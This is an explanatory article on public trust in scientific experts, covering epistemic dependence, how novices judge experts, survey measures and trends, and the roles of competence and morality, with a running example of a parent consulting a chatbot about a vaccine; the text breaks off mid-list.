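# Why the public trusts or distrusts scientific experts, and what this predicts for trust in AI

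## Why do people have to trust scientists they cannot check?

Trust in scientific experts is the willingness to rely on what scientists say about matters one cannot check. Almost everyone relies on scientists in this way to some degree. Parents who could not test a single claim in a vaccine leaflet still have their children vaccinated, and people who have never seen a climate model vote on energy policy. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a layman could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Sociologists and psychologists now use surveys and experiments to study who trusts scientists, how much and why. Many people also put medical and scientific questions to chatbots, which run on large language models (AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own), and they cannot check most of those answers either.

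A parent with no medical training might have a week to decide whether to give their child a booster vaccine. A national health agency recommends the vaccine, but a physician with a large online following advises against it. At some point that week, the parent asks a chatbot whether the child should get it.

### Depending on evidence that other people hold

To check the agency's recommendation, the parent would need the trial data, enough statistics to read them, enough immunology to know which side effects to look for, and a way to confirm that the trial staff recorded what they saw. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued that a layperson may not have done the inquiry behind a belief, may lack the competence to do it, may be unable to assess the experts' evidence, and may not even understand that evidence when someone explains it. Philosophers call this epistemic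 dependence. According to the definition in *Trust in Science*, a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, one person depends epistemically on another when, for example, the other has the evidence and relying on that person is more rational than investigating alone or spending a great deal of time mastering the evidence.

Hardwig thought that a belief held in this way can be rational, because the parent can have good reasons to believe that the agency has good reasons to believe the booster is worth having. These reasons are odd because they concern the agency and not the vaccine. The case for the vaccine is no stronger after the parent learns that the agency has studied it. But it would be worse to say that only first-hand evidence can make a belief rational. People's beliefs would then become less rational as their society learned more, since each person would hold a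 smaller share of the relevant evidence. And a parent who spent the week reading up and then overruled the agency would probably end up with a cruder and less tested belief than the agency's.

Scientists also have to trust most of science without checking it, including much of their own field. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported 47 events involving short-lived "charmed" particles. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then analysed more than two million photographs. No single person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the theoretical revisions that the result might require. The National Academies'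 *Society's Choices* (1995) describes scientists as largely laypersons outside their own specialities. Hardwig thought this reliance on others explained why researchers are horrified when someone uncovers a fraud in their field, because each has to admit how much of their own work rests on results they never verified.

### Trust, reliance and deference

The parent depends on the agency, and trust is one response to that dependence. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control the other. A parent who accepts the booster on the agency's word exposes the child to harm if the agency is wrong or dishonest.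 But accepting the booster does not prove that the parent trusts the agency. A parent may go along only because the school will not admit an unvaccinated child. Mayer and colleagues argued that people often cooperate without trust when they have no alternative, or when someone powerful would punish the other party for betraying them.

Scientists whose work people cannot check are harder to trust than a friend. *The Problem of Trust Without Intimacy* (Smith, 2022) takes its title from the sociologist Anthony Giddens's phrase for the modern predicament in which people have to act on advice they do not understand from people they neither know nor love.

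Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that it is a property of the person relied on, whereas trust is an attitude of the person who relies on them. People can therefore trust frauds and distrust honest experts. Surveys record only perceived trustworthiness, which Mayer and colleagues traced to a source's apparent ability, benevolence and integrity.

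To defer is to adopt a source's judgement because it is that source's, instead of making one's own assessment. A parent who could follow the trial report and came to agree with it would not be deferring. Hardwig held that a rational layperson should usually defer to expert opinion where it exists, but may refuse on the ground that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more for a layperson than for the expert's peers, because peers can test a biased colleague's arguments, while the layperson can only accept or reject them.

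Many philosophers also separate trust from mere reliance. Annette Baier argued that only trust can be betrayed. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed if it fails to ring, but the clock has not betrayed them. An agency that hid a side effect would have betrayed the parent, but it is less clear that a chatbot could betray anyone. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that some scholars deny AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions in the way humans do. The definition of trust from Mayer and colleagues could more easily include chatbots, since it requires only that the trusting person *perceive* the other party as acting of its own will.

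### Five kinds of evidence a novice can use

Deference is poor guidance when two experts disagree. Hardwig granted this, and concluded that a layperson facing divided experts must either suspend belief or decide on some nonrational basis. Suspending belief does not help the parent much, because letting the week run out is also a decision about the booster. In a later paper, from 1991, Hardwig called lay trust in experts "at least partially blind".

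The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to the word. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons of a different sort for thinking that one expert is better placed than another. The question for him was whether a novice can find such reasons while remaining a novice, and he listed five places to look:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
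2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by people competent to rate them, including the degrees and licences that such people award;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

The parent has some of this evidence about the agency and some about the chatbot, in rather different proportions.

**Arguments.** Most of the premises in a dispute about a vaccine are what Goldman called esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. The parent can still watch how the dispute goes. If the agency answers every objection from the online physician, and the physician never answers the agency's, that is a modest sign that the agency knows more. But Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly. The parent may also never see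 an exchange, because a health agency mostly publishes leaflets. The parent can ask the chatbot for the case in favour, the case against and a reply to each, and get them in seconds. But Goldman thought quick, smooth answers were a very tenuous sign of expertise even in people, because coached witnesses give them too.

**Agreement.** Other countries' agencies and the paediatric associations may back the booster, and it is natural to count them up. Goldman showed with a little probability theory when counting works. Let H be the claim that the booster is worth having, X the first source's endorsement of H, and Y a second source's endorsement. How far the two together should move the parent depends on this product:

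P(X | H) / P(X | not-H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)

Suppose the agency is nine times as likely to endorse a good booster as a bad one, so the left-hand ratio is 9. If a second body echoes the agency 80% of the time, whether the agency is right or wrong, it contributes 0.8/0.8, or 1, and the parent learns nothing from it. The second body's agreement is informative only if that body could have caught the agency's mistake. A body that ran its own trial might agree 80% of the time when the agency is right and only 20% of the time when it is wrong, which contributes 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raises the product to 36.

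Scientists criticise one another, and Goldman thought a novice could often presume some independence among them. The online physician will answer that the consensus is groupthink. Levy argues that to settle this, the parent would have to know how much deference among immunologists is healthy, which requires real knowledge of the field. The chatbot may be even less independent. If it endorses the booster because the agency's web pages were in the text it learned from, it is what Goldman called a "non-discriminating reflector", and its endorsement adds no evidence to the agency's. Asking three more chatbots does not help if they learned from the same pages.

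**Appraisals and credentials.** The agency's staff have medical degrees and years of relevant work, which the parent can look up. But the online physician has a medical degree too, so the credential does little to help the parent choose between them. The chatbot has no degree or licence to practise. Its nearest equivalents are scores on medical examinations and assessments by outside testers, which the parent can use if they know to look for them and can tell a careful test from an advertisement. A parent who relies on credentials or assessments is using some experts to check others, which Hardwig regarded as a more refined way of depending on experts rather than a way to avoid it.

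**Interests.** Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The parent can find out who funds the agency, who paid for the trial and whether the physician sells a rival remedy. The chatbot's maker is usually a company that openly has a product to sell, but it is much harder to see whether and how that interest affects an answer about a booster. Goldman worried more about a bias shared across a whole field, because the other experts a novice might consult would have it too.

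Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A forecaster who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise, and a novice can recognize this without having any. A novice can judge a mechanic in the same way, by whether the repairs work.

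This method is hard to apply to vaccines. A child who stays well after the booster looks the same as one who would have stayed well without it, so the parent knows the agency's record mainly through statistics compiled by other experts. The parent may know a good deal about the chatbot first-hand, from months of using it for recipes, travel plans and homework, and some of its answers are easy to check. But ability is specific to a domain, as Mayer and colleagues stressed, so a good record with recipes is weak evidence of ability in immunology.

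Goldman called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". Levy is more pessimistic. He accepts that people use these five kinds of evidence and that they are the right kinds, but he argues that novices can use them only to extend trust they already have. If the paediatric association supports the booster, a parent who trusts the family paediatrician will count that in the booster's favour, while a parent who trusts the online physician will put it down to groupthink. Neither parent can tell whether they trusted the right doctor to begin with. Levy seems right about arguments and agreement, because judging them takes much of the knowledge the novice lacks. His objection is weaker for a track record that anyone can check, since nobody needs astronomy to see whether a predicted eclipse happens. But for a great many scientific questions, no such check is available in time, and people fall back on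 cues. Surveys and experiments can show which cues they use.

### What would make scientists a precedent for AI

Trust in scientists would be a good guide to trust in AI if people were in the same position with both, judged both by the same signs, and faced the same kinds of loss. Any one of these conditions could hold without the others.

Most readers cannot assess a peer review or a research finding, whether a person or an AI produced it. In 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research noted that entire encyclopedias had already been made with language models, and that AI systems were being developed as peer reviewers and scientists. Because readers cannot check such work, Marchal and colleagues adopt Hardwig's idea of epistemic dependence and ask what could justify trust in these systems. Hardwig also required that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone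 who holds the evidence. When a chatbot repeats an agency's advice, the chain runs back through the agency to the people who ran the trial. The chain may end at the AI itself when the system is highly capable, meaning that most users and sometimes even specialists cannot check its answers.

The signs matter because they are what research on trust in scientists has measured. If the parent judges the chatbot as people judge an agency, by whether it is knowledgeable, is honest and has their child's interests at heart, whatever raises or lowers trust in scientists should move trust in AI in the same direction. If the parent judges it by speed, price or a pleasant manner instead, decades of findings about scientists may predict little about trust in AI.

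The parent can make two mistakes with advice from either the agency or the chatbot. Following bad advice exposes the child to a needless risk, and refusing good advice leaves the child unprotected against the disease. More trust makes the second mistake less likely but the first more likely, unless it goes to sources that deserve it. Bad advice can also harm more than one family, because an agency's mistaken recommendation can reach everyone who follows the agency, and a chatbot's mistaken answer can reach everyone who asks it the same question.

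## How is trust in scientists measured, and how high is it?

Most of what researchers know about public trust in scientists comes from surveys, and their results depend a good deal on what they ask. In 2025, 52% of Americans told the Wellcome Global Monitor, a worldwide survey by a British health charity, that they trusted science "a lot" (Salisbury, *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling*). That October, only 28% told the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that they had "a great deal" of confidence in scientists. Wellcome asked about trust in science, whereas Pew asked about confidence that scientists serve the public, and the two surveys offered different answer choices.

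### One question or twelve

The simplest way to measure trust in scientists is to ask a single survey question. Since 1973, the General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC runs from the University of Chicago, has asked how much confidence people have in "the people running" several institutions, including "the scientific community". Respondents can answer "a great deal", "only some" or "hardly any". Pew asks about scientists in general, not just the leaders of science. Its question is how much confidence people have in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public", with four answers that run from "a great deal" to "no confidence at all".

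Pew's wording comes close to asking about benevolence, meaning how much a source seems to care about the people who rely on it. Someone who thinks scientists are competent but selfish should give a low answer, and Pew would count that person together with someone who thinks scientists are well-meaning but incompetent. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that general questions like these capture only some of the qualities that make scientists seem trustworthy, such as expertise.

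A single survey question can miss much of what people think about scientists. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reports a February 2023 survey of 1,638 American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In that survey, 84% were very or somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their own fields. Yet only 42% agreed that scientists share their values, and 70% thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

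Longer questionnaires are meant to measure these judgements separately. Readers use the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, which Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published in 2015, to rate one particular expert, such as the author of a health website. They rate the expert on scales between opposite adjectives, such as competent and incompetent, honest and dishonest, or moral and immoral. The ratings yield scores for expertise, integrity and benevolence, which are similar to the three qualities Mayer and colleagues had proposed for organisations. The inventory suits experiments because a psychologist can change one sentence on the website and see which score changes.

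Cologna and colleagues measured trust in scientists as a group with 12 questions, based on a review of earlier measures by the communication researcher John Besley and colleagues. The questions cover competence, integrity, benevolence and openness (a perceived willingness to listen and be transparent). Respondents rate, among other things, how qualified and honest scientists are, how concerned they are about people's well-being and how much attention they pay to others' views. Each answer is on a scale from 1 to 5, and a respondent's trust score is the average of the 12 answers.

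The Annenberg Center's researchers divide the ground differently, into five factors:

- credibility, for instance whether scientists are competent and honest;
- prudence, for instance whether science replaces old problems with new ones;
- unbiasedness, for instance whether scientists would publish an unwelcome result;
- self-correction, for instance whether they change their minds when new evidence comes in;
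- benefit, for instance whether their findings have helped the country and "people like me".

Much of this is about how scientists conduct their work, which the 12-item scale touches only lightly.

Pollsters still use single questions because they are cheap to ask and because changing an old question would break the trend. Single questions probably also rank people in roughly the same order as the long scales. Cologna and colleagues asked a single confidence question alongside their 12 items, and they left confidence out of their statistical modelling because it overlapped too much with other variables. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how strong the correlation is. Even a very high correlation would only mean that people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other. They could still have quite different reasons for their scores.

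The long scales measure how trustworthy people think scientists are. Cologna and colleagues also asked three separate questions about how willing people were to rely on scientists, and those who rated scientists as more trustworthy were more willing to rely on their guidance. There is some evidence that such answers also matter outside the survey. The communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson and colleagues questioned a panel in five American states seven times between April 2020 and March 2021. They combined answers about the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the leaders of the national health institutions and the government scientist Anthony Fauci into one measure of trust in health authorities. According to Lupia and colleagues, people who scored higher on this measure were more likely to say they would take a COVID-19 vaccine. Their answers don't show whether they were later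 vaccinated, but intending to take a vaccine is closer to deference than rating somebody's honesty.

### Science, scientists and scientific methods

Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists rather than "science" because people asked about "science" may think of universities, a body of knowledge, laboratory methods or a particular scientist. They began by defining scientists as people who study "nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things", a definition that includes historians, whom few people would otherwise have thought of.

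Cologna and colleagues also asked people whether scientific methods are the best way to find out if something is true, and 75% agreed. Agreement had a correlation of 0.47 with trust in scientists, so people's views of the methods account for only about a fifth of the variation in their trust in scientists. A person can believe in controlled trials and still doubt the people who run them. Earlier American research, which Cologna and colleagues cite, found that less educated people trusted scientific methods more than scientific institutions.

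Whether a survey asks about "science" or "scientists" can make little difference to worldwide totals. In Wellcome's 2020 survey, 41% of people trusted science a lot and 43% trusted scientists a lot, according to Lab Online's *Public trust in scientists rose during the pandemic*. If the same is true in the United States, the gap between 52% and 28% comes mostly from other differences in wording. The kind of scientist matters more. In a survey of 4,262 British adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science, 63% rated their trust in scientists at least seven out of ten, but only 34% rated their trust in scientists in private companies that highly, according to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026).

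### Sixty-eight countries on one scale

Cologna and colleagues asked their 12 questions to 71,922 people in 68 countries, which have 79% of the world's population. A consortium of 241 researchers collected the answers between November 2022 and August 2023, in 37 languages and almost entirely online. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance. The average score was 3.62, with a standard deviation of 0.70, on a scale where 3 means neither high nor low trust and 4 means somewhat high. No country had a low average.

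The survey probably overstates trust in scientists a little in some places. It was conducted online, so it missed people without internet access. In several countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and India, the questionnaire was in English or French, which Cologna and colleagues think brought in too many educated people. They also excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and about a quarter of those who reached the second check failed it. Weighting by age, gender and education corrects for some of this, but it can't replace the missing views of people who never took part.

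A different problem affects the comparison between countries. Before ranking countries on a scale, researchers need to know that the scale works in the same way in each of them, a property called measurement invariance. The standard model for a person's answer to one question is

answer = τ + λ × trust + error

Here λ is how many points the answer rises for each extra unit of trust, and τ is the starting level, which reflects how readily people in a country give that question a high mark regardless of their trust. The weakest form of invariance, *configural* invariance, requires only that the same questions group together under the same dimensions in every country. *Metric* invariance also requires λ to be equal across countries, and *scalar* invariance adds the requirement that τ be equal.

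Suppose that people in two countries trust scientists equally, at 3.5, and that λ is 1 in both, but τ is 0 in the first country and 0.3 in the second. The difference in τ might arise because the second country's word for "honest" is weaker praise, or because people there think it rude to give anyone a low rating. The average scores will be 3.5 and 3.8, so the second country will look clearly more trusting, although the whole gap comes from the measurement. If λ differs too, the same real change in trust will look larger in one country than in the other, and it becomes risky to compare how strongly trust is related to, say, education in each.

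Cologna and colleagues found only configural invariance. This is common in surveys that span many languages, but it means that a country's exact rank deserves little weight. The finding that most people in most countries lean towards trust is much more reliable, because the overall average would have to fall by about 0.6 points to reach the midpoint. Comparisons among people within one country are also more reliable, provided they understand the questions the same way. Most of the variation in trust is within countries, and differences between countries account for only 17% of it.

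Rankings from other surveys give further reason for caution. Russia and Kazakhstan scored relatively low in the 68-country study, while Nigeria and Kenya scored well. Chemistry World reported that in Wellcome's 2018 survey, the largest shares of people with a great deal of trust in scientists were in Uzbekistan, Belgium and Tajikistan. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026) orders countries by the share who told Wellcome in 2025 that they trust science "a lot", with Spain first at 67.9% and Togo at 5.8%. Such a ranking depends on one answer to one question. If people in one country avoid emphatic answers, that country will rank low even if nearly everyone there has some trust in science.

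### The American trend

Repeating one question in one country avoids the translation problem. Pew has asked Americans how much confidence they have in scientists 11 times since 2016, and has asked the same question about other groups. The table shows the percentage of people with either a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each group. A dash means that Pew did not ask about the group that year or described it differently.

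| Group | Mid-2016 | April 2020 | Autumn 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 84 | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| Scientists | 76 | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| The military | 79 | 83 | 74 | 76 |
| Police officers | – | 78 | 69 | 70 |
| School principals | – | 83 | 66 | 70 |
| Religious leaders | 52 | 63 | 54 | 56 |
| Journalists | – | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Business leaders | 41 | 48 | 35 | 36 |
| Elected officials | 27 | 36 | 25 | 28 |

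*Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) stresses that confidence remains lower than at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The fall of ten points is far too large to be sampling error. But whether Americans have lost confidence in scientists depends on the starting year, because confidence rose from 2016 to 2020, dropped until 2023 and then recovered slightly. In October 2025 it was one point higher than in 2016, and the share with a great deal of confidence was seven points higher, at 28% compared with 21%.

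The General Social Survey has found for 50 years that more than 80% of Americans have at least some confidence in the people running the scientific community, according to *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026). The share with a great deal of confidence fell sharply in 2022. These figures are averages across the population, and the gap between Republicans and Democrats is wide and growing.

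Lupia and colleagues argue that the recent decline is not specific to science, because confidence in other institutions fell by as much or more. The table shows that confidence in every group did fall between April 2020 and autumn 2023, but scientists lost 14 points, more than any group except school principals. The military, the police and religious leaders each lost nine. Scientists did better in proportional terms, losing about a sixth of the people who had been confident in them, while business leaders lost over a quarter and elected officials almost a third. By October 2025, scientists' loss since April 2020 had shrunk to ten points, and only school principals and business leaders had lost more.

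A shared decline suggests a shared cause, such as general anger at authorities after the pandemic. The decline still matters to a health agency that needs people to take its advice.

### A crisis or not?

Wellcome (2026) surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries for the latest edition of its Global Monitor. It also has results from 2018 and 2020 for 108 of those countries. These earlier results appear in *Trust in science falls fastest among those left behind*, an article on the website of the vaccine alliance Gavi.

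| Share of respondents (%) | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some trust in science | 77 | 80 | 72 |
| Little or no trust in science | 13 | 13 | 19 |
| "A lot" of trust in scientists | 34 | 43 | 32 |

The table can accurately be used to support either an alarming or a reassuring account. The share of people worldwide with strong trust in scientists fell from 43% to 32% in five years, a drop of about a quarter. But that share is within two points of its 2018 level, and nearly three-quarters of people still trust science.

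Part of the contrast comes from the starting year, and part from the cut-off between answers. The figures for trust in science alone show the effect of the cut-off. The share of people with "a lot" of trust fell 15 points, from 41% in 2020 to 26% in 2025, while the share with at least some fell only eight. The share answering "some" must therefore have grown by about seven points, from 39% to 46%. (These sums are approximate, because the 41% comes from 113 countries and the 26% from 140.) In net terms, roughly half of the drop in "a lot" consists of people who still trust science, but less strongly. Their shift counts as lost trust if the cut-off is "a lot", but not if it is "at least some".

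People who disagree about whether there is a crisis mostly agree on these numbers. David Bersoff, head of research at the Edelman Trust Institute, told Pearson that the idea of a pervasive lack of trust was "completely unfounded". His institute's 2025 survey of 28 countries found that 76% of people trusted scientists and 49% trusted government leaders. Jamieson sees "a rhetoric of science in crisis" that goes back to worries in the 2010s about results that other laboratories could not reproduce. On the other side, Pearson quotes an executive order in which President Trump said that confidence in scientists had "fallen significantly" over five years. Pew's figures support this, though the five-year period began when confidence was at its peak.

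Evidence of declining trust is stronger in Britain. Pearson cites a survey in which 84% of people had at least some trust in science, but the share with a lot of trust had dropped from 63% in 2020 to 34%. Some of that drop may be due to a change of method. The 2020 figure came from landline calls to a sample of 1,000 that included Northern Ireland, according to a note in More in Common's *Institutional trust Science*. A long-running British survey also found a fall, though a smaller one. According to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll*, the share who agreed that scientists want to make life better for the average person fell from 82% in 2019 to 70% in 2025, the lowest since 2005.

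In Africa and Western Asia, trust fell in every wave of the Wellcome survey from 2018 on, so the decline there was not simply a return to normal after the pandemic. Evelyn Gitau of the Science for Africa Foundation blamed vaccine shortages and research priorities set elsewhere, and said the pandemic "didn't actually change the trajectory for us". Mark Henderson of Wellcome saw no "wholesale collapse" but spoke of "fragility underneath the surface".

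Trust has fallen but not collapsed. In the United States, the evidence fits a decline from an unusual high. The worldwide picture is somewhat worse, because trust in 2025 was below its pre-pandemic level. The most worrying figure in Wellcome's data is probably the rise in the share of people with little or no trust in science, from 13% to 19%. Cologna and colleagues reject the talk of a general crisis but warn that a distrustful minority can sway policy, particularly if it gets a lot of media coverage or includes people in power.

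## Does trust depend more on competence or on honesty and good intentions?

People rate scientists higher on competence than on honesty, good intentions or willingness to listen. Competence matters a great deal to trust, but most people already assume scientists are competent. People who trust scientists and people who don't tend to disagree more about scientists' honesty and motives than about their skill.

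### Two models of what people judge

An expert can have some of the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model, competence, integrity and benevolence, without having the others. A parent deciding on a booster may doubt a health agency's benevolence, thinking its immunologists are brilliant and honest but care more about national infection figures than about one child. A parent who thinks the agency would hide a rare side effect to prevent a panic doubts its integrity, even if the motive is kind. In 2021, John Besley and colleagues suggested adding openness to the list, since an agency could have all three qualities and still never answer a parent's questions.

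In 2014, the psychologists Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree used a simpler model from research on stereotypes, in which people judge any social group by its competence and warmth. According to *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2024), Fiske and Dupree suggested that people see scientists as competent but may trust them somewhat less because they seem to lack warmth.

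The choice of model matters in practice. If scientists seem unfriendly, they should try to be friendlier, but a friendly manner will not help much if people suspect them of hiding results. "Warmth" in the simpler model covers both problems, although a politician can easily seem friendly but immoral. Fiske later worked with proponents of rival models on a compromise that divides this broad warmth into morality and friendliness, and broad competence into skill and assertiveness. Gligorić and colleagues tested these four dimensions on scientists, using "warmth" to mean only friendliness.

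### What a high score for competence means

Cologna and colleagues scored each quality from 1 to 5 in their 68-country survey. The last column of the table gives the share of people who gave a favourable answer to one of the questions about that quality.

| Quality | Average | Standard deviation | Favourable answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 0.71 | 78% think scientists are qualified |
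| Integrity | 3.58 | 0.78 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 0.82 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 0.86 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

Few people hold the opposite opinions. Only 5% think scientists are unqualified, 11% think they are dishonest and 15% think they are unconcerned about people's well-being. Most of the rest chose the middle of the scale.

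A quality can be essential to trust without explaining why some people trust scientists more than others do. Suppose each person's trust is the average of their ratings of scientists' competence and honesty. If everyone gives a 4 for competence, while ratings for honesty run from 2 to 5, trust will run from 3 to 4.5 and honesty will account for all of the variation. Yet competence counts as much as honesty in each person's judgement, and trust would drop if people began to think scientists were incompetent. A survey cannot show this effect if none of its respondents think scientists are incompetent.

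The high average is not the cause of this. What matters is how much the ratings vary, though high averages often go with little variation because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to spread. Researchers usually compare qualities by their standardised weights:

standardised weight = raw weight × (standard deviation of the quality / standard deviation of trust)

Competence does vary least in the 68 countries, but not by much. If competence and benevolence had equal raw weights, meaning that trust rose by the same number of points for each extra point on either quality, the standardised weight of competence would be 0.71/0.82, or 87%, of the weight of benevolence. The smaller spread would therefore put competence at only a slight disadvantage, and could not explain a large gap between the two.

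### Forty-five kinds of scientist

Most surveys ask about scientists in general. Gligorić and colleagues asked 2,780 Americans about 45 scientific occupations, from agronomists to zoologists. The list came from an earlier study that had asked Americans to name as many kinds of scientist as they could. Each participant rated four randomly chosen occupations on competence (e.g. "unintelligent–intelligent"), assertiveness (e.g. "unconfident–confident"), morality (e.g. "unjust–just") and warmth (e.g. "cold–warm"), using five pairs of opposite adjectives for each. Participants then rated how much they trusted people in each occupation, from 1 to 7.

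Next, participants imagined that they had complete power to decide how to solve a complex problem affecting everyone in the country. They divided 100 points among seven parties according to how strongly they would value each party's input. An equal split would have given each party about 14 points. On average, participants gave 25.5 to the scientists in question, 18.1 to citizens, 16.9 to community leaders and 16.6 to themselves. Friends, politicians and family each got between seven and eight. The problem was imaginary and unspecified, but this task comes closer to measuring deference than a rating does, because giving more points to the scientists meant giving fewer to others.

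Here are the average ratings for eight of the occupations, each on a scale from 1 to 7, and the points they received:

| Occupation | Competence | Morality | Warmth | Trust | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine biologist | 6.21 | 5.88 | 5.81 | 5.54 | 24.8 |
| Rocket scientist | 6.51 | 5.51 | 4.43 | 5.38 | 28.0 |
| Mathematician | 6.33 | 5.48 | 4.22 | 5.27 | 26.4 |
| Medical researcher | 6.17 | 5.59 | 5.01 | 5.26 | 34.5 |
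| Climatologist | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 28.3 |
| Psychologist | 5.76 | 5.56 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 22.6 |
| Economist | 5.70 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 4.28 | 24.1 |
| Political scientist | 5.26 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.71 | 18.4 |

Participants rated economists almost as competent as climatologists but about three-quarters of a point lower on both morality and trust. Warmth predicts trust less well than morality does. Participants found mathematicians much colder than psychologists but trusted them more. Influence also depends on more than trust. Medical researchers received the most influence points of all 45 occupations without being the most trusted, perhaps because participants had a problem like COVID-19 in mind.

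To compare the qualities properly, Gligorić and colleagues set aside the differences between occupations and looked at how people differed in their views of the same occupation. Trust had a correlation of .640 with morality and .525 with competence. But morality and competence also had a correlation of .672 with each other, because people who think well of a scientist in one way tend to think well of them in others. Each quality's correlation with trust therefore includes some of the other's influence. The standard way to separate two overlapping predictors is to subtract the part of each correlation that runs through the other predictor, and then rescale:

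weight of morality = (.640 − .525 × .672) / (1 − .672²) = .287 / .548 ≈ .52

weight of competence = (.525 − .640 × .672) / (1 − .672²) = .095 / .548 ≈ .17

If two people think climatologists are equally competent, but one rates climatologists' morality a standard deviation higher, that person's trust in them will on average be about half a standard deviation higher. When people rate morality equally, a standard deviation's difference in how they rate competence goes with a difference in trust of only a sixth of a standard deviation.

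The two qualities are harder to separate than these weights suggest. Together, morality and competence account for about 43% of the variation in trust. Morality alone would account for 41% and competence alone for 28%. Adding competence to morality explains less than two more percentage points, while adding morality to competence explains 15. The other 26 points reflect the overlap between the two ratings, and the correlations cannot show which quality is responsible for them.

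Gligorić and colleagues' own model included all four dimensions and allowed for differences in how trusting participants were and how much trust each occupation attracted. The weights for trust were .44 for morality, .19 for competence, .08 for warmth and .05 for assertiveness, so warmth added little once the model included morality. A version with only two broad dimensions fitted people's ratings badly.

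Morality outweighed the other traits by much less when the researchers predicted how many points people gave the scientists than when they predicted trust. The weights for points were .14 for morality, .10 for competence and .08 for assertiveness, and warmth had no reliable effect. Gligorić and colleagues think the weights for trust were larger partly because participants rated trust and the adjectives on the same kind of seven-point scale. They also note that people may keep points for themselves or their family for reasons unrelated to scientists.

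The weight of competence was about the same for every occupation, but the weight of morality varied. It was among the highest for scientists working on climate, politics and economics, and higher for pharmacologists than for geographers. Based on the variation Gligorić and colleagues report, the weight of morality is probably between about .25 and .63 for nearly all the occupations, and even .25 is higher than the weight of competence.

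Gligorić and colleagues suggest that morality matters more in contentious fields because people's ideologies and identities shape their attitudes there and the findings have larger moral implications. This is plausible, but they did not measure how contentious each field was. Also, when participants were asked to divide up points, the weight they gave morality did not vary reliably between occupations. Another limitation is that the participants were all Americans on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They leaned slightly liberal, and 61% had at least an undergraduate degree.

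### Parts of trust or causes of it

A link between how moral scientists seem and how much people trust them may not show that one causes the other, because seeming honest may be part of what it means to be trusted. Gligorić and colleagues raise this objection against earlier work on competence, integrity and benevolence, which they regard as components of trust. They also point out that ratings of these qualities overlap so heavily that earlier researchers did not try to compare their contributions. The objection clearly applies to the 12-question scale from the 68-country survey. Its integrity questions count towards a person's average score, so the score depends on integrity by definition.

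Gligorić and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking about trust separately and using general social judgements as the predictors. This only partly solves it. One of their adjectives for morality was "trustworthy", which almost repeats the question about trust. They found the same pattern after removing it, but "just" and "fair" are still close to what many people mean by trustworthy. Trust may also affect the social judgements. Someone who trusts climatologists because their friends do may then describe climatologists as fair.

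Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, so believing that an agency is honest is not the same as trusting it. A parent can believe the agency is honest and still refuse the booster. On that definition, perceived honesty can be a cause of trust rather than a part of it. But people answering a survey question such as "How much do you trust climatologists?" decide for themselves what trust means, and some will report how honest they think climatologists are. The best way to tell whether a quality causes trust or is part of it is to change one quality at a time and see what people do.

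### When competence matters more

Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *'Follow the science'*, ran an experiment of this kind in February 2022 with about 3,000 people, half of them in Britain and half in the United States. About half the participants saw pairs of fictional scientists who were advising the government on COVID-19, and chose which of the two they would trust more to provide reliable information. Each participant made four such choices. The scientists differed in eight attributes, including the quality of their work. These are the gaps, in percentage points, between how often people chose scientists with the better and the worse version of an attribute:

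- 27 points for doing high-quality instead of low-quality work;
- 21 points for not adjusting decisions to suit politicians' beliefs;
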